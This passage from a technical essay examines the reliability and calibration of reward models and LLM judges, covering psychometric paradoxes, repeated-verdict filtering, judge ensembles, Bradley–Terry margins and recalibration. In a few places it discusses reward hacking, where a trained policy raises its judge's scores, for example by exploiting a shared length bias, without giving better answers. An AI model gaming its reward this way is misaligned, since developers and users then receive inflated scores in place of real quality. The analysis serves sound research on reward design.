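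The correction can be large. Hedge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between two tests of how well people hold back a response, and the correction raised it to 0.90. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a reward model and the raters who check it both favour long answers, that shared preference raises the observed correlation, and the correction would inflate it further.

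### The same instrument can be reliable or unreliable

Reliability, the reproducible share of the variance, depends on how much the things being measured differ. Suppose a judge's repeated scores for any one response have a variance of 1. On a mixture of responses from weak and strong policies, the responses' average scores might have a variance of 4, which gives a reliability of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. On responses from one strong policy, that variance might be 0.25, which gives a reliability of 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2, even though the judge is equally noisy.

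Hedge and colleagues demonstrated this with seven well-known psychological tasks, which students completed twice, about three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way a central arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Experimenters repeatedly find that conflicting arrows slow people down. In the first of the three studies, response times had a reliability of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the slowdown (the difference between the two times) had a reliability of only 0.40.

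The drop comes from small differences between people rather than from measurement error, since the slowdown had the smallest error of the three, at 15 milliseconds compared with 24 and 32. Subtracting one time from the other removes each person's general speed, which is where people differ most. If we ignore changes between sessions, the standard deviation across people works out to about 12 milliseconds for the slowdown and about 40 for times with matching arrows. In what is called the reliability paradox, an effect is easier to replicate when people show it to a similar degree, but that similarity makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

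Low reliability is sometimes fixable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of these tasks that force people to process the conflicting information. A reworked flanker task and a combination of two other tasks gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials. The researchers changed what the tasks asked of people rather than stretching the scores afterwards.

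A reward model's reliability figure means little without a description of the responses it was computed on. A developer could raise the figure by adding some gibberish to the test set. The figure can also fall while the policy is being trained, even if the reward model stays the same, because the policy's responses become more alike.

### The attenuation paradox

Higher reliability can even reduce validity, a problem Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces its discovery to Gulliksen, who pointed out in 1945 that a test's variance is greatest when half the people score zero and the other half score full marks. Gulliksen thought this distribution plainly undesirable but found nothing in classical test theory to rule it out.

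Tucker had explained the mechanism in 1946. If all the items on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one item passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The table applies a model like Tucker's to a ten-item test where half the people pass each item and ability is normally distributed. The first column is the correlation between ability and a person's underlying tendency to pass an item.

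| Link between item and ability | Variance of total score | Reliability | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 12.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 18.6 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 25.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Up to a point, stronger items increase the variance, the reliability and the correlation with ability. After that, the variance and reliability keep rising while the correlation falls. The test in the last row has the greatest possible variance and perfect reliability, but it measures ability slightly less well than the test in the first row because it shows only which half of the population a person belongs to. Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would all repeat the same result.

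Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong measure here because the relation between score and ability is curved. A suitable coefficient shrinks the range in which the paradox occurs but doesn't eliminate it. Lord also thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. Tucker was also reluctant to act on the result, and Engelhard, in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, quotes his advice that it is safer for item reliabilities to be too high.

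Lord argues that a single validity coefficient averages over very different cases, and that what matters is how well a test discriminates for a particular decision about a particular person. A two-valued score is excellent for a pass-or-fail decision if the cutoff is at the right level. A reward of 0 or 1 therefore suits a mathematics problem with one correct answer. It suits essays much less, because it treats all essays on the same side of the cutoff as equal. Yang and colleagues' method of increasing reward variance has a similar drawback, because it moves scores towards Gulliksen's extreme distribution.

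Few reward models are likely to be precise enough to reach the last rows of the table. A more common problem is systematic error that several items share. *Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions*, a 2020 article on test construction, attributes trade-offs between reliability and validity to this shared error, and argues that test designers usually resolve them by sacrificing validity. Suppose nine of a rubric's ten criteria partly reward length and the tenth checks a date. The nine agree with one another but not with the tenth, so a designer could make the total more reliable by deleting the only criterion that catches a wrong date.

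### Separating response contrast from judge noise

Language models that act as judges often give different verdicts when asked again, so developers can measure this part of the error directly. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, do so for the criteria in a rubric. If q is the chance that the judge passes a particular response on one criterion, the variance of the verdicts splits in the same way as that of a pass-or-fail test item:

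Var(verdict) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is the response contrast, which comes from stable differences between responses, and the second is the judge noise.

One verdict per response can't separate differences between responses from randomness in the judge's verdicts. If a judge passes 8 of 16 responses, it could be certain about every response or tossing a coin for each one. Yin and colleagues show that the probability of any set of single verdicts depends only on the average pass rate, so no statistical method can recover the split from them. A second round of verdicts would distinguish the two judges, because the certain judge would repeat all 16 verdicts and the coin-tossing judge would repeat about 8.

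Let φ be the contrast divided by the total variance, which is the reliability of a single verdict. Averaging K independent verdicts on each response leaves the contrast unchanged and divides the noise by K. The reliability of the average is therefore:

φ / (φ + (1 − φ)/K) = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With φ = 0.2, it gives:

| Verdicts per response | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
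|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Each additional verdict requires the same number of extra judge calls but brings a smaller gain. Going from five verdicts to seven required 40% more judge calls, but it changed the trained policies' results by no more than 0.54% and made them worse in three of four settings. The formula also doesn't account for bias. As K grows, the reliability approaches 1 for any criterion with some contrast, even if the contrast comes entirely from length.

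*RAR²* uses five verdicts on each of 16 responses to a prompt to estimate φ for every criterion. It removes a criterion from the reward for that prompt unless there is at least a 55% probability that contrast makes up half or more of the variance in the averages. With five verdicts, contrast reaches half when φ is 1/6. The noisier the judge is on a criterion, the more contrast that criterion needs. The method always keeps criteria for which the verdicts provide too little evidence and those with a weight of 8 or more, so a vital criterion stays in the rubric even if every response meets it.

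### What happened when policies trained on reliable criteria

Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 policies, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on medical, legal, financial and other professional questions. They compared their method with RaR and POW3R. RaR uses all the criteria and also averages repeated verdicts. POW3R emphasises criteria whose verdicts differ between responses but doesn't check whether the differences are stable. The figures are average scores over five test sets.

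| Training reward | 4B policy | 30B policy |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria (RaR) | 30.6 | 43.9 |
| Emphasis on contrast (POW3R) | 32.1 | 45.6 |
| Reliable contrast only (RAR²) | 33.7 | 47.5 |

The POW3R row is some of the better evidence in favour of dispersion. Emphasising criteria with more contrast improved scores by 1.5 and 1.8 points over using all the criteria unchanged. Checking that the contrast was reproducible added a further, slightly larger gain. The check helped most when the judge used little reasoning, raising scores 6.7% above POW3R's on the medical questions and 12.2% above on the legal and financial ones. This fits the explanation that a noisier judge produces more false contrast for POW3R to emphasise.

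The benefit depends on which criteria are removed. On the medical questions, the smaller policy scored 46.2 with all the criteria, 49.7 with *RAR²*, and 43.1 when the researchers removed a similar share at random. The threshold also matters a lot. At 40% instead of 55%, the filter removed only 1.6% of the criteria and the score was 46.7. At 70%, it removed 25.8% and the score fell to 44.6, worse than with no filter. Yin and colleagues justify their choice mainly by the removal rates, but they made these comparisons on the held-out questions, so the reported advantage may be slightly overstated.

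*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similarly narrow optimum with a different filter, which drops responses on which two judges disagree. The best threshold raised the score on a set of medical questions by about 1.6 percentage points. A stricter threshold, which dropped about 14% of responses, and a looser one, which dropped about 2%, both did worse. Discarding unreliable scores evidently also discards information, and developers can easily discard too many.

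All the scores for *RAR²* come from gpt-oss-120b, the same model that supplied the rewards in training. The policy could have learned to raise its scores from this model without giving better answers. Yin and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The experts preferred the *RAR²* policy's answer on 72 of 100 medical questions and the RaR policy's on 9. On the legal and financial questions, they preferred the *RAR²* policy's answers by 79 to 18. This is the strongest evidence that the method improved the answers and not just the scores.

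Another of their results is harder to interpret. They report that the judge agreed with experts on 72.2% of legal and financial items under RaR and 95.9% under *RAR²*. The second figure counts a removed criterion as correct if the experts would also have removed it. But the share of items on which judge and experts both said "pass" or both said "fail" also rose, from 72.2% to 82.3%. Removing items can't produce more matching verdicts, so something else must have differed between the two comparisons. The experts labelled items under different instructions for each method, which may partly explain the rise.

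### Steadier verdicts that were less accurate

More than 40% of the criteria were unstable by the researchers' definition during training on the medical questions. That definition is strict, because a criterion counts as unstable even if only one verdict out of five differs from the others on slightly more than a quarter of the responses. Many of these criteria would still have had a usable signal after averaging.

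Current judges also don't always give the same answer the same score. When Yin and colleagues had three models grade 100 fixed answers four times each, GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times for 76% of the answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash for 40%. The average standard deviation of an answer's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

Greedy decoding is an easy way to remove this variation. A language model normally samples each word from a probability distribution, but under greedy decoding the model always picks the most probable word, so it tends to give the same verdict every time. Greedy decoding made the judge's verdicts steadier, but it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with sampling at high reasoning effort.

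Greedy decoding can make a judge's scores more reliable but less valid. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes a response in three samples out of five. Averaging the samples gives the response 0.6, which at least indicates doubt. If greedy decoding returns "pass", the response gets 1 every time. This moves the error from the noise term to the contrast term, where repeating the judgement can't detect it.

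### A signal-to-noise check

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters uses reliability when designing rewards for its own language models. They distinguish discriminative reliability from agreement with subject-matter experts, which they treat as the basis of a reward's validity. Experts can't re-examine a judge every time a developer edits its instructions, so the company runs a cheaper reliability check first.

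The check uses a fixed set of prompts with several responses each, and the judge scores every response several times. The variance among repeated scores of one response, averaged over all the responses, is the judge noise. The developers then take one score per response at random, as training would, and find the variance within each prompt's group. That variance contains both signal and noise, so they subtract the noise:

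SNR² = (variance of single scores within a group − judge noise) / judge noise

If the variance within groups is 1.5 and judge noise accounts for 1.2 of it, the remaining 0.3 is signal. The squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR²) is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so the SNR is 0.5. The reliability of one score is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, as in the Spearman–Brown example. An SNR of 1 corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. If a judge's scores are unrelated to the response, the expected SNR is zero, however widely the scores are spread. The SNR can therefore reveal a fault that would look like a strength if we measured only raw dispersion.

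Chen and colleagues use the ratio to compare judge models, instructions, amounts of reasoning and the number of criteria per call. They found that it predicted whether a reward would rise during training, though a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers. They reject configurations in which noise dominates but don't try to maximise the ratio. This is sensible, because a program that counts words has no noise and therefore an infinite ratio. A developer who maximised the ratio might also choose greedy decoding, even though it reduces accuracy.

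Viswanathan and colleagues give the same name to a different ratio. In one of their models, each response is either good or bad, good responses score higher by s on average, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. Their ratio, s/σ, determines the reward model's accuracy. At a ratio of 1, a random good response outscores a random bad one 76% of the time, and at a ratio of 2, 92% of the time. If a reward model consistently prefers longer answers among equally good ones, that preference counts as noise in this ratio but as signal in the Thomson ratio. The s/σ ratio is closer to what a developer wants to know, but calculating it requires knowing which responses are good.

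### When every repeat gives the same score

Trained reward models with a numerical output have almost no judge noise, so both the *RAR²* filter and the Thomson check would pass them automatically. To assess their reliability, researchers have to vary something other than the scoring run, such as the training run or the wording of the response. The resulting estimate treats the effects of whatever they vary as error and includes the effects of whatever they hold fixed in the signal.

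Retraining a reward model with different random seeds tests how much its scores depend on chance in training. Ideally, researchers would split the variance in score gaps between responses into a part that all the retrained models share and a part specific to each model. They would use gaps rather than raw scores because each model's zero point is arbitrary. If the shared variance were 3 and the model-specific variance were 1, a single model's reliability across training runs would be 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

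*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* provides part of such a comparison. It uses ten output layers trained on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. For preferred responses in four sections of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the output layers differed by more than a constant. Part of the difference could still be in scale, which would change the gaps but not the rankings. It is unclear whether this design overstates or understates the disagreement between separately trained models. The ten layers share a frozen network, which makes them more alike, but nine started afresh and trained for only half a pass through the data, which may have left some random differences.

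Reward models built on the same pretrained network can share its errors. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models that performed almost equally well on data like their training data. On other data they diverged, especially if their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. The researchers then used one reward model to choose the best of several responses and scored that choice with the others. Models from the same pretraining run as the chooser overestimated the response's quality. If only the final stage of training had been repeated, these errors would have recurred and looked like reproducible signal.

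Rewording a response is another way to test reliability. If five versions of an answer have the same meaning and are equally clear, any variance in their scores is error, even though each version gets the same score every time. Equivalent versions are hard to write, however, and a rewording that makes an explanation clumsier should lower its score.

### What disagreement between reward models shows

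Developers can also score each response with several reward models and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what this can detect. After putting the judges on a common scale, they divide each judge's error on a response into a shared part and a part of its own. With J judges whose own errors are independent:

variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

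expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(own)

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula at all. Here are two invented panels of four judges:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of each judge's own error | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Error variance of the average score | 1.025 | 0.25 |

The judges in Panel 2 disagree ten times as much, yet their average score is much more accurate. High disagreement is good evidence that individual judges make errors, but judges who mostly agree may all be making the same errors.

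Afrin and Shihab prove that more scores from the same judges can't solve this problem. Suppose every judge adds a point for each extra 100 words. Either longer answers really are better by that amount, or all the judges share a bias. The scores would be the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as known correct answers, can decide between them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for training. If the reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, the policy trained on their average approaches the best achievable policy as the ensemble grows. If they share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best according to the biased average.

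In practice, judges share many errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, they used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Selecting answers by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Penalising answers on which the judges disagreed gave no clear further improvement. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the differences might be larger with a better model.

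Disagreement can still help limit damage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting policy wherever the ten output layers disagree. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, 80 times with this adjustment and 80 times without it. A larger reward model rated 5% of the policies trained with the adjustment worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of those trained without it. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable. As written, the algorithm multiplies the usual penalty by the variance of the scores, which was typically above 3. The penalty was therefore probably several times stronger overall, and part of the benefit may have come simply from changing the policy less.

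Measuring shared error requires an independent standard of quality, and a single stronger judge is a flawed one. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the standard looks like error shared by the whole panel, while the panel's disagreement stays the same. Two standards with unrelated errors would solve this, because only the panel's real shared error would appear against both. But when they compared two possible standards, reward models from different families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Answer keys can serve as the standard for the mathematics problems, but there are none for open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models.

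## When do large score gaps show overconfidence?

If a reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, the margin, or gap, between two responses' scores implies a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one, such as 73% for a margin of 1 and 95% for a margin of 3. If people prefer that response less often than the margin implies, the model is overconfident, meaning its scores lie too far apart. Repeating a measurement can't show this. Calibration is the agreement between the implied probabilities and the observed frequencies.

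*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score isn't the probability that a response is correct, so a safety filter that needs that probability must first convert the scores. The margin between two scores gives the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but only on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a judge grades responses from 1 to 10, or a developer has divided the scores by their standard deviation, a margin of 3 doesn't imply a 95% probability.

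### What tripling the margin costs

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73.1% of the time. A reward model that scores A higher by 1 is perfectly calibrated on this pair. Multiplying its scores by 3 doesn't change the ranking but raises the implied probability to 95.3%.

Two common measures penalise this change. Log loss, which is also the loss used in Bradley–Terry training, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability for A and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. With a margin of 3, the log loss is 0.049 when the person chooses A and 3.049 when the person chooses B, so the expected loss is 0.731 × 0.049 + 0.269 × 3.049 = 0.86.

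| Margin | Implied probability of A | Accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.69 | 0.250 |
| 0.33 | 58% | 73.1% | 0.63 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.58 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 0.86 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73.1% | 2.69 | 0.269 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at a margin of 1 and rise when the margin is smaller or larger. At a margin of 3, log loss is worse than it would be for a model that assigns both responses equal probability. The Brier score rises less because its penalty for a single error is at most 1, while log loss has no upper limit.

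### Spread as a cost

In 1982, the psychologist J. Frank Yates split the Brier score into parts that show what spread contributes. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes it out:

Brier score = Var(outcome) + Var(forecast) + (mean forecast − mean outcome)² − 2 Cov(forecast, outcome)

The forecast here is the implied probability that people prefer A. Its variance is taken across pairs, so it differs from reward variance. The outcome variance depends only on people's choices. The forecast variance adds to the Brier score, so greater spread worsens the score unless the covariance offsets it. Only the covariance can do this, and it is large when the model gives A a high probability on the pairs where people choose A.

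In the example, suppose people prefer A 73.1% of the time in half of the pairs and B 73.1% of the time in the other half. In each pair, the model favours the response that people prefer more often.

| | Margins of 1 | Margins of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Forecast variance | 0.053 | 0.205 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × covariance | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.246 |

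Tripling the margins roughly doubles each forecast's distance from 50%. This doubles the forecasts' covariance with the outcomes but nearly quadruples their variance, and the added variance increases the mean squared error more than the added covariance reduces it. Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance of their forecasts as small as they could without losing their ability to tell cases apart.

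Hebling Vieira rearranges the same terms into three that can't be negative. One is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. This term is smallest when forecasts vary as much as outcomes do, but only a perfect forecaster's forecasts should vary that much. When forecasts correlate imperfectly with outcomes, their best standard deviation is the outcomes' standard deviation multiplied by the correlation. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, which is the standard deviation of the calibrated forecasts. The overconfident forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.45, so they do better on this term even though they vary too much.

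### When more spread is better

A wide spread of scores is a strength once a model is calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is on particular outcomes, subject to calibration. For yes-or-no events, a concentrated forecast is one close to 0% or 100%, so *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) equates sharpness with the variance of the forecast probabilities.

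Yates's formula shows why the condition matters. If a model is calibrated, people choose A in 73% of the pairs where it gives A 73%, in 90% of those where it gives A 90%, and so on. The covariance then equals the forecast variance, the bias is zero, and the formula reduces to:

Brier score = Var(outcome) − Var(forecast)

The forecast variance has changed sign. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the general result that, for forecasts calibrated in this sense, minimising the loss is the same as maximising sharpness.

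A reward model can become sharper without losing calibration only by learning something new. Suppose the 73.1% in the example is an average over two kinds of pair. In 79% of the pairs, people prefer the response the model scores higher 90% of the time. In the other 21%, that response contains a factual error, and people prefer it only 10% of the time. A second reward model that detects the errors can correctly predict 90% for the first kind and 10% for the second. Its forecast variance is 0.160, three times that of the original model, and its Brier score is 0.09 instead of 0.197. The model with tripled margins has a higher variance, 0.205, but the worst Brier score of the three.

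Good calibration alone doesn't make a reward model useful either. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group pairs by implied probability, take the difference in each group between the average implied probability and the observed frequency, and average these differences, weighted by group size. The model with tripled margins has an ECE of 0.22, while a useless model that gives both responses 50% on every pair has an ECE of zero. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that such measures can reward a predictor that always returns the average.

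### How training inflates margins

Hard labels are one cause of overconfidence. If three out of five annotators prefer A, developers often record only the majority's choice. The loss for that pair then keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. With a soft label of 60%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, which implies a 60% chance that an annotator prefers A. Training on all five votes separately gives the same best gap, because three votes favor a larger gap and two favor a smaller one.

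A network can also become overconfident when each pair has only one vote. If people choose the more detailed of two similar responses in 731 of 1,000 pairs, a model that responds only to detail fits these votes best with a margin of 1. A large network can also learn incidental features that identify the 269 exceptions. Once it orders all 1,000 pairs to match the votes, the data are what statisticians call separable, and the votes no longer limit the margins. The incidental features don't help on new pairs, so the model still disagrees with people at least 27% of the time, now with much larger margins.

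Longer training makes this overconfidence worse, though at a decreasing rate. The gradient that increases a correctly ordered pair's margin is 1 minus the pair's implied probability. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero. For a single pair, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so raising it from 3 to about 5 takes around ten times as long. Developers can limit the growth by penalising large parameters or by stopping when the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise.

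### Soft and hard labels compared

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models with both kinds of label on four datasets that have several votes per pair. People cast the votes in three of the datasets, while ten reward models supplied them in PersonalLLM. As expected, the models trained on soft labels had smaller margins. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B reward models on PPE's human votes:

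| Training data | Accuracy (soft / hard) | Log loss (soft / hard) | Brier score (soft / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.696 / 0.888 | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.679 / 0.678 | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.883 / 1.002 | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.759 / 1.232 | 0.262 / 0.310 |

The choice of label hardly affects accuracy, but hard labels clearly worsen the log loss for three of the four datasets. On PersonalLLM, they raise accuracy by a point but increase the log loss by more than half. With HelpSteer2, the labels make no difference in this comparison, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref had higher accuracy and a better Brier score (0.194 against 0.209) on RewardBench with hard labels. Soft labels don't fully solve the problem, since three of the four soft-label models have a log loss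 above 0.693, the value for giving 50% to every pair.

The two kinds of model performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but policies trained with PPO on the hard-label model's scores soon deteriorated. Larger margins may have contributed, because tripling every score has the same effect on the training objective as dividing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy by three.

### Quality and uncertainty in one number

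Soft labels also have a drawback. Fang and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A margin near zero may mean that all the annotators find the two responses about equally good, or that half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

One alternative is to give each response a mean score and a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues call this a Gaussian reward model, in which the probability that people prefer A is:

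P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean_A − mean_B) / √(sd_A² + sd_B²))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Preferences don't determine the difference in means and the standard deviations separately. A difference in means of 0.36 gives a probability of 60% if both standard deviations are 1, and so does a difference of 3.6 if both are 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

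That proof covers only a change of scale applied to all responses at once. The relative uncertainties might in principle be recoverable if each prompt had many responses that annotators compared with one another. But preference datasets usually have just two responses per prompt, and in practice the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

To solve this, the researchers collect two further labels for each response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response is above a low threshold of quality, and the other whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two probabilities are enough to determine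 both the mean and the standard deviation. In simulations where the researchers knew the true values, the model with anchors recovered both, while the models trained only on preferences didn't.

On real data, anchors improved both accuracy and calibration in most comparisons. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the anchor labels came from the scores of a strong Skywork reward model or DeepSeek judges, and the competing methods in the main comparison had no access to these labels. Part of the improvement may therefore come from copying a better judge instead of from separating quality and uncertainty. Best-of-N selection provides more direct evidence that the uncertainty estimates are useful. Choosing responses by a low quantile, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, gave better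 results.

### Measurements on benchmarks and human votes

Whether a margin is overconfident depends on whose judgements it should predict. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model that supplied some of the anchors, shows how much this matters. The last row of the table gives the log loss of a model that has the same accuracy and whose confidence on every pair equals that accuracy.

| | RewardBench | PPE human votes |
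|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| Brier score | 0.060 | 0.252 |
| Log loss | 0.247 | 1.063 |
| Log loss with constant, correct confidence | 0.251 | 0.638 |

Large margins are justified on RewardBench, where one response is usually clearly better. The same model is badly overconfident on human votes. It is 7.5 percentage points more accurate there than the best of the 1-billion-parameter models above, but it has a worse log loss than all but one of them.

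Results on benchmarks with clear answers therefore tend to look reassuring. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for models of two representative sizes. The researchers had rejected training settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 on similar data, so these models are probably better calibrated than most. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50% but tended to be slightly overconfident when they were more certain. The researchers attribute the diminishing gains from larger models to greater overconfidence.

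A reward model can be both better calibrated and more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a probability for each quality rating instead of a Bradley–Terry score. The untrained language model had an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. The best trained version had an accuracy of 90.9% and an ECE of 5.2%.

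In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. However, the formula in their appendix divides each response's raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas Bradley–Terry scores must be exponentiated first. Otherwise, negative scores can produce impossible probabilities, and adding a constant to all four scores changes the result. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they didn't measure the calibration of the score margins.

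### Pairs on which annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most of the disagreements came from ambiguous prompts or differences in taste. Length was a factor in about 40% of disagreements, and errors in the responses in 14% to 24%.

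A calibrated reward model should give contested pairs smaller score gaps than pairs on which everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave both kinds of pairs similar gaps, even when trained on every individual vote. One of their models predicts ratings from 1 to 5, so its gaps are in rating points and don't imply probabilities. When trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, it had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The average was higher, at 1.34, on contested pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

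A contested pair can warrant a nonzero margin. If three out of four annotators prefer A, a margin of 1.1 is correct. The error is giving such a pair the same margin as one on which all four agree. Predicting a distribution of scores instead of a single score raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.16 for telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

Training on every vote instead of majority labels reduced the models' confidence overall. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 79% on agreed pairs and 66% on ties. Training on all the votes lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave 84% and 76%. The figures for ties somewhat overstate the overconfidence, because the average can't fall below 50% and any random variation in the margins raises it.

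### Unfamiliar problems

Evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from a different type of reward model, the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Researchers often interpret the score as the probability that the policy will go on to reach the correct answer. Park and colleagues tested this interpretation by having six policies complete partial solutions many times and counting how often they succeeded.

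The main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, mostly overestimated the chance of success. On MATH500, whose problems resemble its training data, its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 depending on the policy. On AIME problems, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. For one policy the ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.51, although for the weakest policy it fell slightly. The AIME problems are both harder and less similar to the training data, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. A process reward model also gives the same score whichever policy will continue the solution, so that score can't be right for both a weak policy and a strong one.

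This kind of overconfidence does harm when the system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample, but not when it only ranks solutions. With 64 samples per question, the weakest policy got 47.6% of MATH500 questions right. When the system used the original scores to set the number, it took about one sample per question and accuracy fell to 22.8%. After recalibration, it took 64% of the original number of samples and got 46.2% right.

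### What a single rescaling can and can't fix

Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every margin by one number, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, describes it as probably the most widely used method. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled examples. In the opening example, a temperature of 3 turns the margin of 3 back into 1 and restores the correct probability without changing any ranking.

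Dividing the scores by a temperature can correct average overconfidence. A large enough temperature brings every probability close to 50%, where the log loss is 0.693, so rescaling alone can improve any model with a higher loss, including the Skywork model on human votes. But the temperature that suits human votes would push the same model's probabilities much too close to 50% on RewardBench, where its score gaps are already about right.

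Rescaling also can't fix confident errors on particular pairs. In the earlier example, 21% of the favoured responses contain a factual error. If the model gives every favoured response a margin of 3, a temperature of 3 lowers its confidence to 73% on all of them. That matches how often people prefer the favoured responses overall, so the ECE is zero. But on the pairs with errors, the model still gives 73% to a response that people prefer only 10% of the time, and no positive temperature can reverse the model's preference. Its Brier score is 0.197, compared with 0.09 for the model that detects the errors.

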